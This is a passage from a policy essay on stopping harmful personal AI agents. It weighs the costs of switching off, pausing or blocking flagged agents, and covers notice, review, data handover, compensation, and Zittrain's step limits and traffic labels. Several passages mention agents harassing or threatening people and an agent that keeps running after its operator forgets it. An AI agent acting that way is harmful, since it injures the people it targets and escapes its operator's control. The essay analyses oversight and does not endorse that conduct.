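| Switch off all flagged agents | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 times *C* |
| Pause all flagged agents | 950 | 9,990 | 1.05 times *C* |
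| Switch off only those a reviewer confirms | 855 | 999 | 1.17 times *C* |

Pausing the flagged agents and switching off only those the reviewer confirms are harmful combines the last two measures. It still leaves 145 harmful agents running, because the detector misses 50 and the reviewer wrongly clears 95.

The results depend heavily on how many agents are harmful. If 10,000 of the million agents were harmful instead of 1,000, about half of those the same detector flagged would be harmful, and *H* would need to be only slightly larger than *C*. With 100 harmful agents, *H* would have to be about 105 times *C*. Nobody has a reliable figure for personal agents, so a company that quotes only its detector's accuracy has not shown that its shutdowns do more good than harm.

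### What the calculation leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. In the example, 9,990 people who did nothing wrong bear a loss so that the victims of 950 others are protected. The vendor making the decision may bear neither the users' losses nor the victims', and so has little reason to estimate either carefully.

Adding up losses can also override rights. The rule would let a vendor disable a blind person's only means of reading mail if that spared enough other people a few seconds of spam. Someone who takes rights seriously would refuse to trade a grave loss to one person for trivial gains to many. For the same reason, they would not leave one person exposed to threats, no matter how many operators found the agent convenient.

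Because *C* is an average, it doesn't show how much the worst-affected people would suffer. If 1% of the wrongly flagged operators relied on their agents to order medicine, a shutdown that looked acceptable on average would put about 100 people at risk. The rule also leaves out the loss to operators whose agents are harmful, although a hijacking victim loses a useful agent too. If every operator's loss counts, the multiple for switching off flagged agents rises from 10.5 to 11.5. The detector also has a drawback, because it has to examine what all million agents are doing.

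Irreversible harm needs separate treatment. Nobody can compensate a person whom an agent has driven to suicide, and a deleted memory may be impossible to recover, but a pause is temporary. If better evidence would be available in a day, it makes sense to pause the agent in the meantime when the possible harm to the victim is permanent and the harm to the operator is not, but it rarely makes sense to delete anything before then.

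### Conditions of a fair stop

These gaps suggest that a stop should rest on evidence about the particular agent, because better evidence raises *p*. Suppose a harmful agent is 20 times as likely as a harmless one to draw a complaint, and complaints are independent of the detector. A flagged agent that also has a complaint against it is then about 66% likely to be harmful, up from 8.7%. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on shared systems that agents will need, proposes channels for reporting incidents, open both to people and to other agents that have dealt with the one at fault. Reports can be false or coordinated, so a reviewer should ask to see the messages themselves.

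The person deciding should also prefer the least restrictive measure that would work, and can use the same arithmetic to compare measures. The following figures are based on the assumption that the harm is 20 times as bad as wrongly switching off an agent.

| Measure | Cost if the agent is harmless | Share of harm prevented | Expected benefit at 8.7% | Expected benefit at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
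| Block messages to one person | 0.01*C* | 50% | 0.9*C* | 6.6*C* |
| Pause the agent | 0.1*C* | 80% | 1.3*C* | 10.5*C* |
| Switch it off | *C* | 100% | 0.8*C* | 12.8*C* |

With weak evidence, a pause does the most good, followed by the block and then switching off. Once someone complains, switching off does the most good. This supports a graduated response, with stricter measures as the evidence improves. Someone who gives extra weight to the operator's rights might still start with the block, because it does almost as much good as a pause and hardly affects an innocent person.

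The operator should receive a notice when the stop begins, through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the page that internet providers show to quarantined customers. The notice should say who stopped the agent, why, and on what date the pause will end. The date matters particularly to people attached to an agent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a company might reverse a change could get stuck in long attempts to fix it, whereas endings that users chose and understood as final helped them find closure. An open-ended pause could therefore be harder on such people than its minor practical effects suggest.

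Advance warning also helps when there is no victim to protect. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. This is another reason for vendors to announce a model's retirement well in advance.

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI also include requirements on copying data, giving notice of termination and handling appeals. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how users reacted on the social network RedNote, analysing 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Several large providers restricted or retired the companions that users had created, while others kept operating with adjustments. Providers differed in how much warning they gave and whether users could still access their histories, so the shared rules did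 not guarantee equal treatment. The study can't show that the rules caused any particular closure.

Many users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but saved conversations did not always restore the shared memories or the familiar way of talking. Running a companion at home gave users more control, but not everyone had the equipment or skill. Access to data should therefore give an operator the agent's memory, persona, schedule and list of unfinished tasks, as well as old messages, in a form that another program can use. If the agent was harassing someone, a vendor holding those files should leave the victim's details and any stolen passwords out of what it hands over.

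Someone other than the person who ordered the stop should review it quickly. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer would return 8,991 harmless agents to their operators, which is most of the benefit of pausing agents instead of switching them off. The operator should be able to respond to the evidence, and the complainant should learn the outcome before the agent restarts.

Restoring an agent takes more than turning it back on. Yuan and colleagues found that users judged whether a companion was the same one partly by how it expressed itself, so they may not consider it restored if the vendor returns its memory but substitutes a different model. For an ordinary agent, the bigger danger is that it will resume outdated jobs, such as paying a bill that the operator already paid by hand during the pause. Victims need restoration too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes rollbacks, which void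 or undo an agent's actions. A rollback can't make someone forget a threat, but it could have returned the other gym member's place on the waiting list.

Medicine has a comparable standard for ending support. A group led by the neurologist Michael Okun reviewed 734 articles and found only seven relevant to the abandonment of neurological implants, so it developed a definition with patients, companies and other interested parties. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* lists the failures that count as abandonment, including neglecting basic parts of patient consent, withdrawing reasonable support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, and ignoring urgent needs that affect safety. A vendor could meet a similar standard by explaining at sign-up how it might stop an agent, maintaining the service for the promised period, and making sure a stop doesn't leave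 anyone without medicine.

The last condition is compensation for operators whose agents were wrongly stopped. A flat payment of $20 to each of the 9,990 innocent operators in the example would cost about $200,000, or $210 for each harmful agent caught. If the company that ordered the stops had to pay, it would have a reason to improve its detector. But a company that pays only for wrongful stops, and not for harm it fails to prevent, will stop too few agents, just as the one-sided penalties in the House bill could make it stop too many. It should pay part of the cost of both mistakes. A flat payment would be quick but far too small for someone who missed a medical appointment, so larger losses would need a court claim of the kind Crootof proposes.

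### Agents that nobody is watching

Most of these conditions assume that somebody has noticed the agent and can reach its operator. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain worried in 2024 about agents that keep running after their operators have lost interest. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he imagines someone paying $500 for an agent to make a particular person miserable wherever that person's name appears online, then forgetting the grudge while the agent keeps running.

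Zittrain bases his solution on the way the internet handles data. Each packet has a limit, called its time to live, on how many times routers may pass it along. Routers discard a packet that has reached its limit, so a misdirected one can't circulate forever. Zittrain suggests that an agent should similarly stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. Some kinds of agent could have higher limits than others, and a visible label would let outsiders know to be wary of an agent allowed a million steps.

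A step limit works without a detector, an accusation, or anyone reading the operator's files. But it stops harmless agents along with harmful ones, so to be justified in the invented case, the harm it prevents must be about 999 times the burden on each harmless operator. That is realistic only if restarting is very easy, such as a single tap on a phone. The limit would also do little against an operator who still wants to harass someone, because that person would restart the agent too.

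The number of steps an agent takes is a crude measure of its danger. If each check counted as a step, an agent that checked for work every half hour between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. would reach a limit of 1,000 steps in about a month without doing any work. Another agent could send hundreds of threats before reaching the same limit. Counting actions that affect other people, such as payments and messages to new recipients, would be better.

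An operator may miss a renewal because they are in hospital, while their agent at home orders their medicine. When the time limit expires, the agent should first be blocked from contacting new people or starting new tasks. It could continue essential jobs for a few more days while it alerts someone the operator has chosen. As with escrow, the limit would be more reliable if mail companies and shops enforced it on the accounts that agents use.

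Zittrain also proposes labels that mark an agent's traffic and let others reach the person or process behind it. He compares them to car number plates, which let a witness report a car without learning who owns it. A label would have helped Shambaugh complain about MJ Rathbun without publicly appealing to everyone who ran OpenClaw, and it would let a reviewer notify the operator. To encourage labelling, Zittrain suggests capping the liability of those who use it, but a cap could leave a badly injured victim bearing part of the loss unless insurance covered the rest. He also expects businesses to be more suspicious of unlabelled agents, which could encourage labelling without limiting the victim's claim.

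His remaining proposal is that an agent should put its user's lawful interests ahead of those of the company supplying it, as a good financial adviser does for a client. Under this duty, a vendor could not disable a customer's agent just to steer the customer towards its own product. The duty resembles Crootof's duty of loyalty, but it would need no separate exception for harassment because it covers only lawful interests.
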